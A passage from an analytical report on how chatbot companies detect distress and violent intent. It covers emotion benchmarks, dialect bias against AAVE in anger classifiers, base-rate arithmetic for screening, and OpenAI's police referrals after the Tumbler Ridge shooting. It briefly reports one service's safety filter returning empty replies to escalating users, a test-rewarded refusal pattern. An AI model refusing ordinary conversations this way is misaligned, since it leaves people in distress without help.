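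Identifying which of eight emotions a scene suggested was harder. Without emotion words, scores fell by 1–7%, least in the larger models, but stayed between 0.93 and 0.99. These scores look far better than the results in the previous studies, but Keeman wrote the scenes and decided which emotion each one conveyed. Because the scenes weren't real messages, nobody could say that a label misdescribed what they had felt. A scene written to convey grief is also much easier to classify than a real message from someone who is grieving, relieved and angry with the hospital.

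The perfect score for detecting emotion is good evidence that language models do more than match keywords. The score is less useful for safety monitoring than it sounds, because most emotional conversations are about ordinary troubles.

### Recognising a crisis

Welfare monitoring has to recognise when a person is in crisis, a task that falls between detecting emotion and naming it. Current models can usually do this, at least when the person is fairly open about the crisis.

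The most detailed test is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation came with a checklist of what a good reply should do. Three language models graded replies from 25 models against these checklists and agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

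The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis, weighted by importance, and the best met 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, met only 20.2%. Median scores for responding to the crisis were lower, at 70.3% for pointing users to suitable resources and 46.0% for calming the situation.

In 35.3% of the study's conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its reply missed at least one resource step that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with missed steps and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, although in some the model had mentioned it earlier and dropped it from the final reply. The other 5.5% offered none. That is a serious failure for the person concerned, but it is a failure of response rather than of emotion recognition.

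An explicit crisis is easier to recognise. Someone who writes that they have chosen a method and a night has stated the important facts, so the model doesn't have to infer a mood. It also doesn't have to decide whether the person feels despair, shame or grief, because the right response to all three is much the same. If the model is unsure, it can ask.

Intent to harm others is harder to detect than emotion because the writer may not have decided anything yet. Annotators can debate whether a message sounds angry, but whether its writer will hurt someone depends on later events they cannot see. Like an emotion label, a label such as "dangerous" in the training data would be a stranger's guess, but about what the writer will do rather than what the writer feels.

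Models also do worse when the signs of a crisis are less direct. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which models handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but missed signs of eating disorders, which users could present as discipline, fitness or healthy living.

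All the conversations in DistressBench involve users in distress, so it measures whether models notice a crisis but not how often they see one where there is none. This is an important gap in any defence of monitoring that relies on the benchmark. A model that treated every user as suicidal could do very well on its identification criteria. The conversations were also written for the test, in English, and mostly contained three or fewer user messages.

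One of its results illustrates how a safety filter can react to a user's agitation and miss a suicide plan. One model's service sometimes returned an empty reply, apparently because of such a filter. It did so in 34.2% of the conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. This was one service out of 25, and each category contained only 20 to 41 conversations, which the researchers ran three times. A test that rewarded refusals would have counted every empty reply as a success.

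### Anger that is not there

Errors are worse when they fall mainly on one group. The strongest evidence of such uneven errors concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, "they be late" means they are habitually late, not that they are late now.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. They had no record of who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so they wrote software that scored each tweet for features of the dialect, including grammar, slang and some uses of profanity. The scores were higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, which suggests the method worked reasonably well. However, many African Americans do not write in AAVE, and some other people do.

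The researchers then had people label a sample of 875 tweets by hand, about half of them rich in AAVE features. Only African American annotators who spoke the dialect determined the "correct" labels for the AAVE tweets. Outsiders can mistake banter for hostility. For example, "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to a White reader but is often playful in African American communities.

Among tweets that annotators considered free of anger, the popular emotion classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 25% of those with few or no AAVE features.

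The other leading models made fewer mistakes but were no fairer. GPT-4o-mini's average false positive rate for anger was only 12%, but its rate for AAVE was 2.8 times its rate for other tweets, a larger ratio than SpanEmo's. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE as in other tweets. Latimer, a GPT-based model trained further on more diverse writing, had an only slightly lower anger ratio of 2.6. So a company can make its classifier more accurate on average and still leave people who write in AAVE at a relative disadvantage.

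Profanity seems to explain part of the pattern. Labels from the models and from annotators who did not speak AAVE depended more on profane features of the dialect than the African American annotators' labels did. A reader who treats every rude word as hostile will misread "Get your lazy behind out of bed" when it is meant affectionately.

This evidence has weaknesses. Only three annotators spoke AAVE, and a quarter of the AAVE tweets had a label from just one of them. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of 0.05 or more, a very low threshold. A stricter one would have reduced both error rates and might have changed the gap between them. But the dialect speakers generally saw more anger in the tweets than the other annotators did, so the gap is unlikely to come from a reluctance to label tweets as angry. All four of the best-performing models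 also erred in the same direction.

Across the full set of tweets, models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (median correlation 0.27). On its own, this is weaker evidence of bias, because nobody labelled those tweets by hand and people in some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about. Together with the labelled sample, it suggests how misreading a dialect could make some neighbourhoods appear angrier than they are.

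People may write differently to a chatbot than they do on Twitter, and some AAVE speakers switch to a more standard English when they expect an unfamiliar audience. Safety classifiers also look for more than anger. But if a company let signs of anger make its chatbot more suspicious, and two calm users asked the same question in different dialects, the AAVE speaker would be more likely to get the suspicious answer. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small difference in error rates would affect many people.

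### Other people whom software may misread

Race can also affect how people read faces. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research in which White observers often interpreted African Americans' ambiguous expressions as anger. That research tested people rather than software, but face-reading software learns from labels that people supply. If they label a neutral Black face as angry, a classifier can score well by repeating their mistake.

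Speech adds another source of error, because when a monitor works from a transcript, any transcription mistakes become part of what it analyzes. Dorn and colleagues note that Zoom's automatic captions are significantly less accurate for African American Vernacular English. A monitor that analyzed tone directly would avoid these mistakes, but its developers would still need someone to decide what each speaker in the training recordings felt.

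Cultural differences probably also matter for text. In Li and colleagues' study, annotators read the emotions in posts slightly better when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and all of the writers lived in the United States. The gap between an American annotator and a user in Lagos or Jakarta could be larger. DistressBench would not detect it, since its conversations are in English and its checklists are based on American crisis services.

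Software could also misread autistic people if they express feelings in ways that annotators do not expect. A blunt message may look hostile to a reader used to gentler phrasing, and a flat description of something terrible may look calm. People writing in a second language may also sound harsher than they mean to because they know fewer ways to soften a request. These risks follow from how developers build the classifiers, but their size is uncertain. Li and colleagues matched people by age, gender and race, and Dorn and colleagues compared dialects, so neither study shows how often software misreads autistic users or people writing in a second language.

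None of these studies tested a chatbot company's own safety classifier against what its users said they felt. Labat and colleagues' experiment came closest, but its participants were role-playing customers and a person was playing the chatbot.

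## How many harmless people would be flagged?

A screen for users who are planning violence would mostly flag harmless people. Very few users are planning violence, so even a tiny error rate among the rest would produce many more false flags than correct ones. On a service the size of ChatGPT, the screen could flag hundreds of thousands of harmless people, even if it were far more accurate than today's emotion classifiers.

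### Bayes' rule and a worked example

*Bayes' rule* is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to a screen, it gives precision, the chance that a flagged person is a true case. Take the share of all users who are true cases and get a flag, and divide it by the share of all users who get a flag, rightly or wrongly:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

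Here, 1 − specificity is the share of harmless people whom the screen flags by mistake.

Suppose a company screens 900 million users in a week, roughly the number ChatGPT had in February 2026. The rates in this example are all invented. One user in a million is planning violence, or 900 people. The screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it flags 810 of the planners and misses 90. It also flags 0.1% of the other users, or about 900,000 harmless people. Its precision is 810 divided by about 900,800, or roughly 0.09%, which means it flags about 1,100 harmless people for every planner.

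Nobody knows the real base rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against deception, recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates. Precision would be 0.9% if planners were ten times as common as in the example, and about 8% if they were a hundred times as common.

In a laboratory test on 500 planners and 500 harmless people, the same screen would correctly flag 450 planners and wrongly flag an average of 0.5 harmless people, for a precision of 99.9%. It would be that precise in real use only if half of all users were planning an attack. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety tool, warns that precision on a balanced test set like this is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare.

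### Adding human reviewers

Suppose that people review every flag with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which are also invented figures. They would confirm 729 of the 810 planners and wrongly confirm about 9,000 of the 900,000 harmless people. Precision would rise more than eightyfold, to about 7.5%, but the two stages together would miss 171 planners. At five minutes a case, the reviews would take about 75,000 hours a week and require about 1,900 full-time staff. OpenAI counted more than 200 police referrals in a whole quarter, so it evidently acts on far fewer cases than this imaginary company would.

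The 7.5% also depends on the assumption, probably false, that reviewers would clear 99% of the harmless people the software flags. These are the harmless people whose messages look most dangerous, such as crime novelists, people with a dark sense of humour and people venting about an ex-husband. A reviewer who would clear 99% of ordinary users might clear far fewer of them. If reviewers cleared 90%, about 90,000 harmless people would remain flagged and precision would fall to 0.8%. If they cleared half, precision would be 0.16%, hardly better than with the software alone.

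Reviewers who read the same text as the software are not an independent check, because a misleading sentence can mislead both. In Labat and colleagues' customer-service experiment, outside readers agreed with one another about a writer's emotions much more than they agreed with the writer, so a second reader's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers add more when they have information the classifier lacked. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time, which should help, although a long conversation about fictional murders may look worse than a short one.

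### What distress adds

The effect of an extra sign is easiest to calculate with odds. Showing a sign multiplies the odds that someone is a planner by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of planners who show the sign divided by the share of other people who show it.

Suppose half of all planners show distress and 5% of other users do. These rates are also invented, though 5% is not unreasonable, since Anthropic found in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations on Claude's consumer app were emotional ones, such as counselling or companionship. Planners would then be 10 times as likely as other users to show distress (a likelihood ratio of 10), which is slightly more than the crude eightfold difference in suicidal thoughts between mass attackers and the general population. Showing distress would raise a user's chance of being a planner from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 100,000, so the late-night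 writer who hates her boss would still almost certainly be harmless. A company that flagged everyone in distress would flag 450 planners and 45 million others.

The company could instead act only when the original screen flags someone who is also distressed. That would leave 405 planners and about 45,000 harmless people, if distress were as rare among the wrongly flagged as among everyone else. Precision would rise tenfold to 0.9%, but the company would miss half the planners the original screen had flagged.

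Even this gain may not exist. People who type alarming things are often upset, so distress is probably much more common among wrongly flagged users than among users in general. If half of the wrongly flagged users were distressed, the same share as among planners, the distress requirement would remove half of each group and leave precision at 0.09%.

### How many users are in crisis

Distress and suicidal thinking are far more common than planned violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that these shares came to 1.2 million and 560,000 of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT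 each week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than one billion. If the shares have stayed the same, the groups now number at least 1.5 million and 700,000.

These estimates also come from an imperfect screen. OpenAI cautioned that they might change significantly, and that small differences in measurement matter a lot when cases are so rare. It said that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false positives. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

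The estimates still help to show why welfare use is so much easier than enforcement use. Suppose the invented screen, with its 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, looked for suicidal planning instead of violence. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 1.35 million of the 900 million users would be true cases. The screen would flag 1.2 million of them and about 900,000 other people, so its precision would be 57%, compared with 0.09% for violence. It would wrongly flag about the same number of people in both cases, but its precision would be higher for suicide because there are far more true cases to find.

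Treating the suicidal group as potential attackers would be a serious error. Even if all 900 hypothetical planners belonged to it, 1,499 of every 1,500 members would not be planning violence.

Screening for suicidal thoughts and self-harm had a similar precision in conversations with a real chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. A language model screened 600 randomly chosen conversations. Clinicians who read the same conversations without seeing the model's results found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 54.5% and its specificity was 99.2%.

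Most of the researchers worked for Ash's maker. The study had only six true cases, so the real sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Its base rate was 1%, much higher than a general chatbot would have. With the same accuracy at OpenAI's base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of flags would be correct. For the imaginary planners, about 0.01% would be.

### What suicide prediction has achieved

The language model that screened Ash's conversations only had to recognise what people were already saying. Predicting what they will do is harder, and psychiatrists have been trying to predict suicide for decades. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives. He had classed more than half of the patients who died by suicide as low-risk.

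Machine learning still produces mostly false alarms when it is used to predict suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms correctly left unflagged 91% to 95% of the people who did not go on to harm themselves or die by suicide (specificity). But only 6% of the people flagged for suicide died by suicide, and 16% to 17% of those flagged for self-harm were later treated in hospital for it (precision). In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms also missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. An earlier pooled analysis, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, estimated that 34 out of 35 predictions of suicide would be wrong.

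Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the studies to be at low risk of bias. Some studies compared roughly equal numbers of patients who had and had not harmed themselves, which inflates precision as a balanced laboratory test does. One French study of 390 emergency patients, a quarter of whom were true cases, reported 97% precision. An American study of 3.6 million records from mental-health visits, where suicide within 90 days was very rare, reported 0.3%.

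A stricter cut-off raises the share of flags that are correct but misses more people. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* tested models on health records. When the models flagged only the riskiest 1% of mental-health patients, 11% of the flags were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, and the models caught only 18% of the attempts.

Results like these have changed medical practice. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide. Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm, without first sorting patients by predicted risk.

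Unlike most of these models, chatbot companies have the person's own words from that day, so they might do better. But they would be screening the general public, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Spittal and colleagues calculated that, at that base rate, the algorithms they reviewed would have a precision of at most 0.1%. The imaginary planners of violence are a hundred times rarer than people who die by suicide.

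### When is a flag worth acting on?

A screen with low precision can still be useful. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that critics of suicide prediction focus too much on precision, and that the right cut-off depends on what the clinician will do with the result.

Their point follows from a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is a true case, *B* the benefit of acting when the flag is right, and *C* the cost of acting when it is wrong. The expected benefit of acting is *p* × *B*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

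*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Doctors call this the threshold model, and *The threshold model revisited* traces the classic version to Pauker and Kassirer. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula and notes that the balance of harm and benefit is usually subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

A crisis-line message briefly irritates a harmless user, but it could save the life of someone who needs it. If a company thinks one useful message is worth 999 needless ones, it should show the message whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 1 ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.1%. A needless police visit is much worse than a needless message. If the company thinks one useful visit is worth nine needless ones, its threshold is 10%. The reviewed flags in the worked example, at 7.5%, are below that threshold.

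Someone who cares more about preventing attacks could reasonably object to a limit of nine needless visits for each useful one. If they would accept 99, the threshold falls to 1%, and the reviewed flags easily exceed it. The formula can't settle how many needless visits are acceptable, which is what the two sides disagree about. The benefit of visiting a real planner, *B*, is less than the full value of preventing a massacre, because some planners would never have acted and some visits would not stop those who would.

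The company needs a lower threshold for showing someone a crisis line than for sending police. If it used 0.1% for both, it would send police to people who had a 99.9% chance of being harmless. If it used 10% for both, it would withhold the crisis line from someone with a 5% chance of being suicidal. It also needs a separate estimate of each risk instead of a single distress score, because a message can be strong evidence that its writer is suicidal and almost no evidence that he will hurt anyone else.

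Help can be worth its cost even if few of the people flagged would attempt suicide. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite estimates that this is true of safety planning with follow-up phone calls if at least 0.8% of the patients a model flags would attempt suicide, or if 0.07% would die by it. For therapy, the thresholds are 1.7% and 0.2%. The 6% that Spittal and colleagues found for suicide is far above these. The main objection Spittal and colleagues raise still applies when help is scarce, because most of it would go to people who don't need it, while more than half of those who do would get none. But it hardly applies to a helpline number, which a company can show to as many people as it likes.

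The threshold for refusing to help the late-night writer get into her boss's email is also low. People who ask how to get into someone else's account misuse the help far more often than one time in a million, and a refusal does little harm to an innocent user. The company can make that decision from the request alone, without estimating her mood.

### Would a better design change the result?

A company could improve on the screening in the worked example by building a more accurate screen, screening a smaller and riskier group, or waiting for repeated signals. All three would help, some of them enormously, but mostly under conditions that are hard to meet. The table uses the same invented population of 900 million users and 900 planners.

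| Design | Planners flagged | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 810 | 900,000 | 0.09% |
| Original screen, then independent review | 729 | 9,000 | 7.5% |
| Screen with 99.99% specificity | 810 | 90,000 | 0.9% |
| Screen with 99.99% specificity, then independent review | 729 | 900 | 45% |
| Original screen, used only on a group of 100,000 people that includes 100 planners | 90 | 100 | 47% |
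| Two flags from the original screen, with independent errors | 729 | 900 | 45% |
| Two flags, when a fifth of the wrongly flagged are flagged again | 729 | 180,000 | 0.4% |

When the targets of a screen are rarer, it must wrongly flag a proportionally smaller share of harmless people for its flags to be as reliable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of harmless interactions alone. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the interactions it stops are attacks. When attacks are ten times rarer, the defence has to leave 99.9% of harmless interactions alone to do about as well. By the same logic, a screen for something that affects one person in a million has to leave 99.9999% of unaffected people alone.

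Proving that a screen is this good would be difficult. To be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one person in a million, a company would have to test it on about 3 million people it knew were harmless, and the screen could not flag any of them.

Narrowing the population works well if the company has a good reason for choosing the group. People who have named a target might be such a group, and the base rate among them could easily be a thousand times higher than among all users. But as the table shows, the 800 planners outside the group are never screened. Distress is a poor criterion for choosing the group because it raises the base rate only tenfold in the worked example.

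Using repeated signals looks like the easiest improvement, and OpenAI's safety summaries already combine signals from different conversations. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, better use of context raised the rate of safe responses by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm, but by only 16% in cases involving violence against others. Neither these tests nor those of the summaries measured how many harmless people a combination of signals would flag.

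A small real-world example from Ash suggests that requiring repeated positive verdicts can reduce mistaken flags. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge each conversation four times. In September 2025, one positive verdict out of four was enough to flag a conversation. Clinicians read the flagged conversations that a separate classifier had missed and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45 of 276, or 16%. In December, the researchers required three positive verdicts, and clinicians confirmed 35 of 68, or 51%. The stricter rule probably removed many of the model's random errors, but it could not remove misreadings that the model repeats every time. The two months may also have differed in other ways.

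A crime novelist who is wrongly flagged once will probably be flagged again for the same reason. If a fifth of wrongly flagged users are like her, requiring a second flag would still leave 180,000 harmless people flagged, and only 0.4% of the people flagged twice would be flagged correctly. If errors are instead independent, a second flag is strong evidence, but the single flags fall on different people each week, and about 46 million harmless users would get at least one over a year of weekly screening. A company that kept a record of single flags while waiting for a second would then have roughly one user in twenty on record as a suspect.

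## How do AI companies decide whom to report?

OpenAI reports a user to the police when its staff see an imminent and credible risk that the user will harm someone else. The company had loosened its criteria for making these referrals by early 2026, and it made more than 200 in the third quarter of that year. It has not published how many of the referrals led the police to a dangerous person. Much of what outsiders know comes from one user account that OpenAI did not report and two that it did.

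### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI confirmed its part in these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold at the time. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who sign up again had missed. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

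Press reports after the shooting described a disagreement among OpenAI's staff over whether to contact the police. British Columbia, which is suing the company, alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that OpenAI's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, better software and better-trained reviewers would have made no difference, because leaders overruled the people who had read the chats. If it is false, the reviewers judged that the messages fell short of the threshold for reporting, and any fault lay in the threshold or in their judgement.

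The chats are still secret. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said in September that OpenAI had refused to hand them over. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the shooter described a plan, wrote violent fiction or vented, or how ChatGPT replied. They also can't tell whether signs of anger or despair contributed to the flag.

"One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues in its filing. A call might have done so, but that would have depended on what officers found, what they could lawfully do about it and how long they stayed in touch. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, and there may have been no plan to find in June 2025.

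The province filed its lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Victims and their families had already sued in California. The week before the province filed, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' and victims' claims, arguing that the case belonged in British Columbia because it involved the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Sharma answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report. The province also alleges that ChatGPT tended to mirror and validate users in crisis. That complaint is about the product, so it would stand even if OpenAI had called the police, and it is separate from the question of whether any law required the company to call.

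British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating too. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that the commissioner had ordered OpenAI to produce documents and that the company had asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order. Unless these proceedings reveal more, OpenAI's own account of the June decision will be the fullest available.

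### How the rule changed

OpenAI had reasons for setting a high threshold for reporting users. Most people who write about violence to a chatbot are harmless, they expect privacy, and a needless police visit can do harm. O'Leary repeated the point about privacy in her letter but also announced that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible".

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers look for | Credible and imminent planning | Imminent and credible risk |
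| Target, means and timing | Apparently expected in the conversation | No longer required |
| Difficult cases | No outside help mentioned | Mental health and behavioural experts help |
| The Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account | Banned but not referred | Would be referred |

The two main changes could have opposite effects on the number of harmless people reported. A rule that no longer requires a target, a means and a time will cover more people, some of them harmless. Expert advice could keep some of those harmless people from being reported, if the experts are better than ordinary reviewers at telling who poses a threat and who is just having a bad night. OpenAI has not published anything that shows the net effect.

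O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. This is weak evidence for the new rule, because anyone who knows what happened later will find the account alarming. A better test is how many of the other accounts OpenAI banned for violence that summer the new rule would have sent to the police. If it would have sent ten, the rule looks like a clear improvement, but the choice is much harder if it would have sent thousands. Only OpenAI could count them.

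Her statement also stretches the meaning of "imminent", because the shooter attacked about eight months after the ban. If the account would now qualify, either the conversations looked more urgent than that delay suggests, or OpenAI now counts a danger as imminent when it may be most of a year away.

O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, which means that OpenAI had started to rethink its criteria before the shooting. She did not mention any search through accounts that the company had already banned under the older criteria. Such a search would have reopened the files of many harmless people, but it might also have turned up the shooter's.

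The role of emotion in these decisions depends on what reviewers rely on when a user has named no target, means or time. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it assesses serious cases with "structured criteria", but it has not published them. Suppose the late-night writer who hates her boss adds, "I could kill him." She has named a target but no method or date, so under the older criteria a reviewer could close the case quickly. Under the newer ones, the reviewer has to judge whether she means it from her tone, her sleeplessness and whatever she wrote last week. A sensible reviewer would still dismiss the case, but her mood is now part of the decision, even though no published rule mentions it.

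### Two referrals that became public

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a USA Today article, reports that he described his ex-girlfriend's hobbies, the places she often went, his jealousy of the men around her and his hope of getting her back. His messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide, and he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026) adds that he planned to wait for her in a gym car park and shoot her if she turned him down, and that he claimed to have bought several guns.

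OpenAI alerted the FBI in May, and the FBI passed the man's messages to the county sheriff. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reported that detectives compared these with anonymous harassing messages the woman had saved and found details unique to him. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to written threats to kill, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge gave him eight years' probation, including two with an ankle monitor, banned him from having weapons and ordered a mental health evaluation. The judge withheld adjudication, a Florida procedure that keeps a felony conviction off his record despite the plea.

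OpenAI was almost certainly right to report him. His lawyer said he owned no guns, so it is hard to know how close he came to killing anyone. But he was already harassing a real woman, and her screenshots are evidence of that no matter how anyone interprets his chats.

Grief, jealousy and longing after a break-up are among the most ordinary things people bring to a chatbot, so a monitor that reacted to those emotions in his early messages would also have flagged a great many other heartbroken people. His messages stood out because they named a woman and specified a deadline, a place and a weapon. An officer who read them said that they went beyond vague emotional venting and showed signs of rehearsal and planning. Because he had supplied a target, means and timing, he would probably have met OpenAI's older criteria as well. The case therefore supports referrals in general but offers little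 support for the looser rule.

박 dates the man's specific threats to March, and OpenAI reported him in May. If 박's date is right, the deadline the man had set himself passed weeks before the police heard of him. OpenAI may have noticed him late, or it may have waited for a pattern to emerge.

The other case, from Brazil, is still in dispute. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer accused of telling ChatGPT for two months that he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days, and he left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, reported that he was released because of delays in the investigation, so his release does not show that OpenAI was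 wrong.

In both cases the police appear to have received only the user's side of the conversation. The Brazilian man's lawyer says OpenAI handed over his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the officer in Florida described the same gap. Specialists interviewed for *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) questioned how much such evidence can prove without the full context. The replies can completely change what a message means. "I'll do it on Friday" might be a confession, or a line in a story that the user and the chatbot have been writing for a week. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation for this reason, so it is odd that the police, who can arrest someone, get less of it. In Florida the woman's own records filled the gap, but someone who had only ever talked to ChatGPT would have no such records to help or hurt their case.

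### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI said in October that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As Rijo noted, the company supported this with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, which appears to be the Florida case described above. Neither case seems to belong to the quarter that OpenAI was reporting on, the third, which began on 1 July. The company reported the Florida man in May. The Brazilian had spent 54 days in custody by 13 August, so he must have been detained by about 20 June.

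The 200 referrals work out to about two a day, or one that quarter for every 5 million of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. A company that reported everyone who sounded furious to the police would make far more referrals. The low rate suggests that OpenAI's reviewers dismiss or ban far more people than they report, although it does not show that they report the right people.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data between January and June 2026. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI reports users to the police on its own initiative about fourteen times as often as governments send it emergency requests, though the two figures cover different months. The same page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports, or about 700 a day. These probably far outnumber reports to the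 police partly because software can match an illegal image against a list of known files, without anyone having to work out what the sender was planning.

The page gives no count of referrals over violence. OpenAI can evidently track and publish exact figures for reports to outside bodies, so leaving out the figures for violence looks like a choice. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, but Rijo found no commitment to include referrals by country or the number of bans. OpenAI has promised to share "meaningful findings", but it will decide which findings are meaningful.

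### Why a wrong referral would stay hidden

No clearly mistaken referral by OpenAI has become public. This is much less reassuring than it sounds.

The OpenAI referrals that reach the newspapers will mostly be correct ones, whatever the company's real accuracy is. Correct referrals tend to become public because the police make an arrest, prosecutors file charges, and a local reporter finds the court papers, as happened in Florida. A mistaken referral might end with officers talking to someone at home and leave no public record. The person they visit may not learn that the tip came from OpenAI. Even if they do, many people would not want to tell a journalist that the police came because of something they typed to a chatbot in private.

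OpenAI may not know its own error rate either. It learns the outcome of a report only if the police report back, and it has published nothing describing an arrangement for this. The TSA had the same problem with its airport programme. It referred possible terrorism cases to other agencies and seldom heard the outcome. Even complete feedback would leave many cases unresolved. If officers visit a man who wrote about shooting his colleagues, and he then shoots nobody, they may have stopped an attack or frightened someone who was never going to do anything.

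Missed attackers are far more visible than needless referrals. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced scrutiny from ministers, dozens of legal claims and a provincial government's lawsuit over one account that it did not report. It has faced nothing comparable over a needless referral. A company in that position has a strong incentive to report more people, and the public never hears about those harmed as a result. Privacy is the main pressure against reporting, because users who expect to be reported to the police may leave or stop confiding. But that pressure is more diffuse than a lawsuit with a date and a sum of money attached.

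The public evidence can't show whether the current threshold is too low, leading to too many referrals, or too high, leading to too few. A rise or fall next year from the current two referrals a day wouldn't show this either without data on outcomes.

### The people who read the chats

OpenAI's search for dangerous conversations is recent. In early 2025, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times. Within months, the company's software had flagged the Tumbler Ridge account and a reviewer was deciding what to do about it.

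Very few people do this work. The Pulitzer Center describes a small group trawling through millions of messages, and a woman it calls Sarah who felt that she "read people's diaries for a living". Her comparison fairly describes the harm to users. OpenAI limits reviewers' access, keeps the material on secure systems and binds staff to confidentiality, which should prevent leaks. But a stranger still reads users' private messages, even in cases the reviewer dismisses in a minute, and OpenAI's published account does not mention telling the user.

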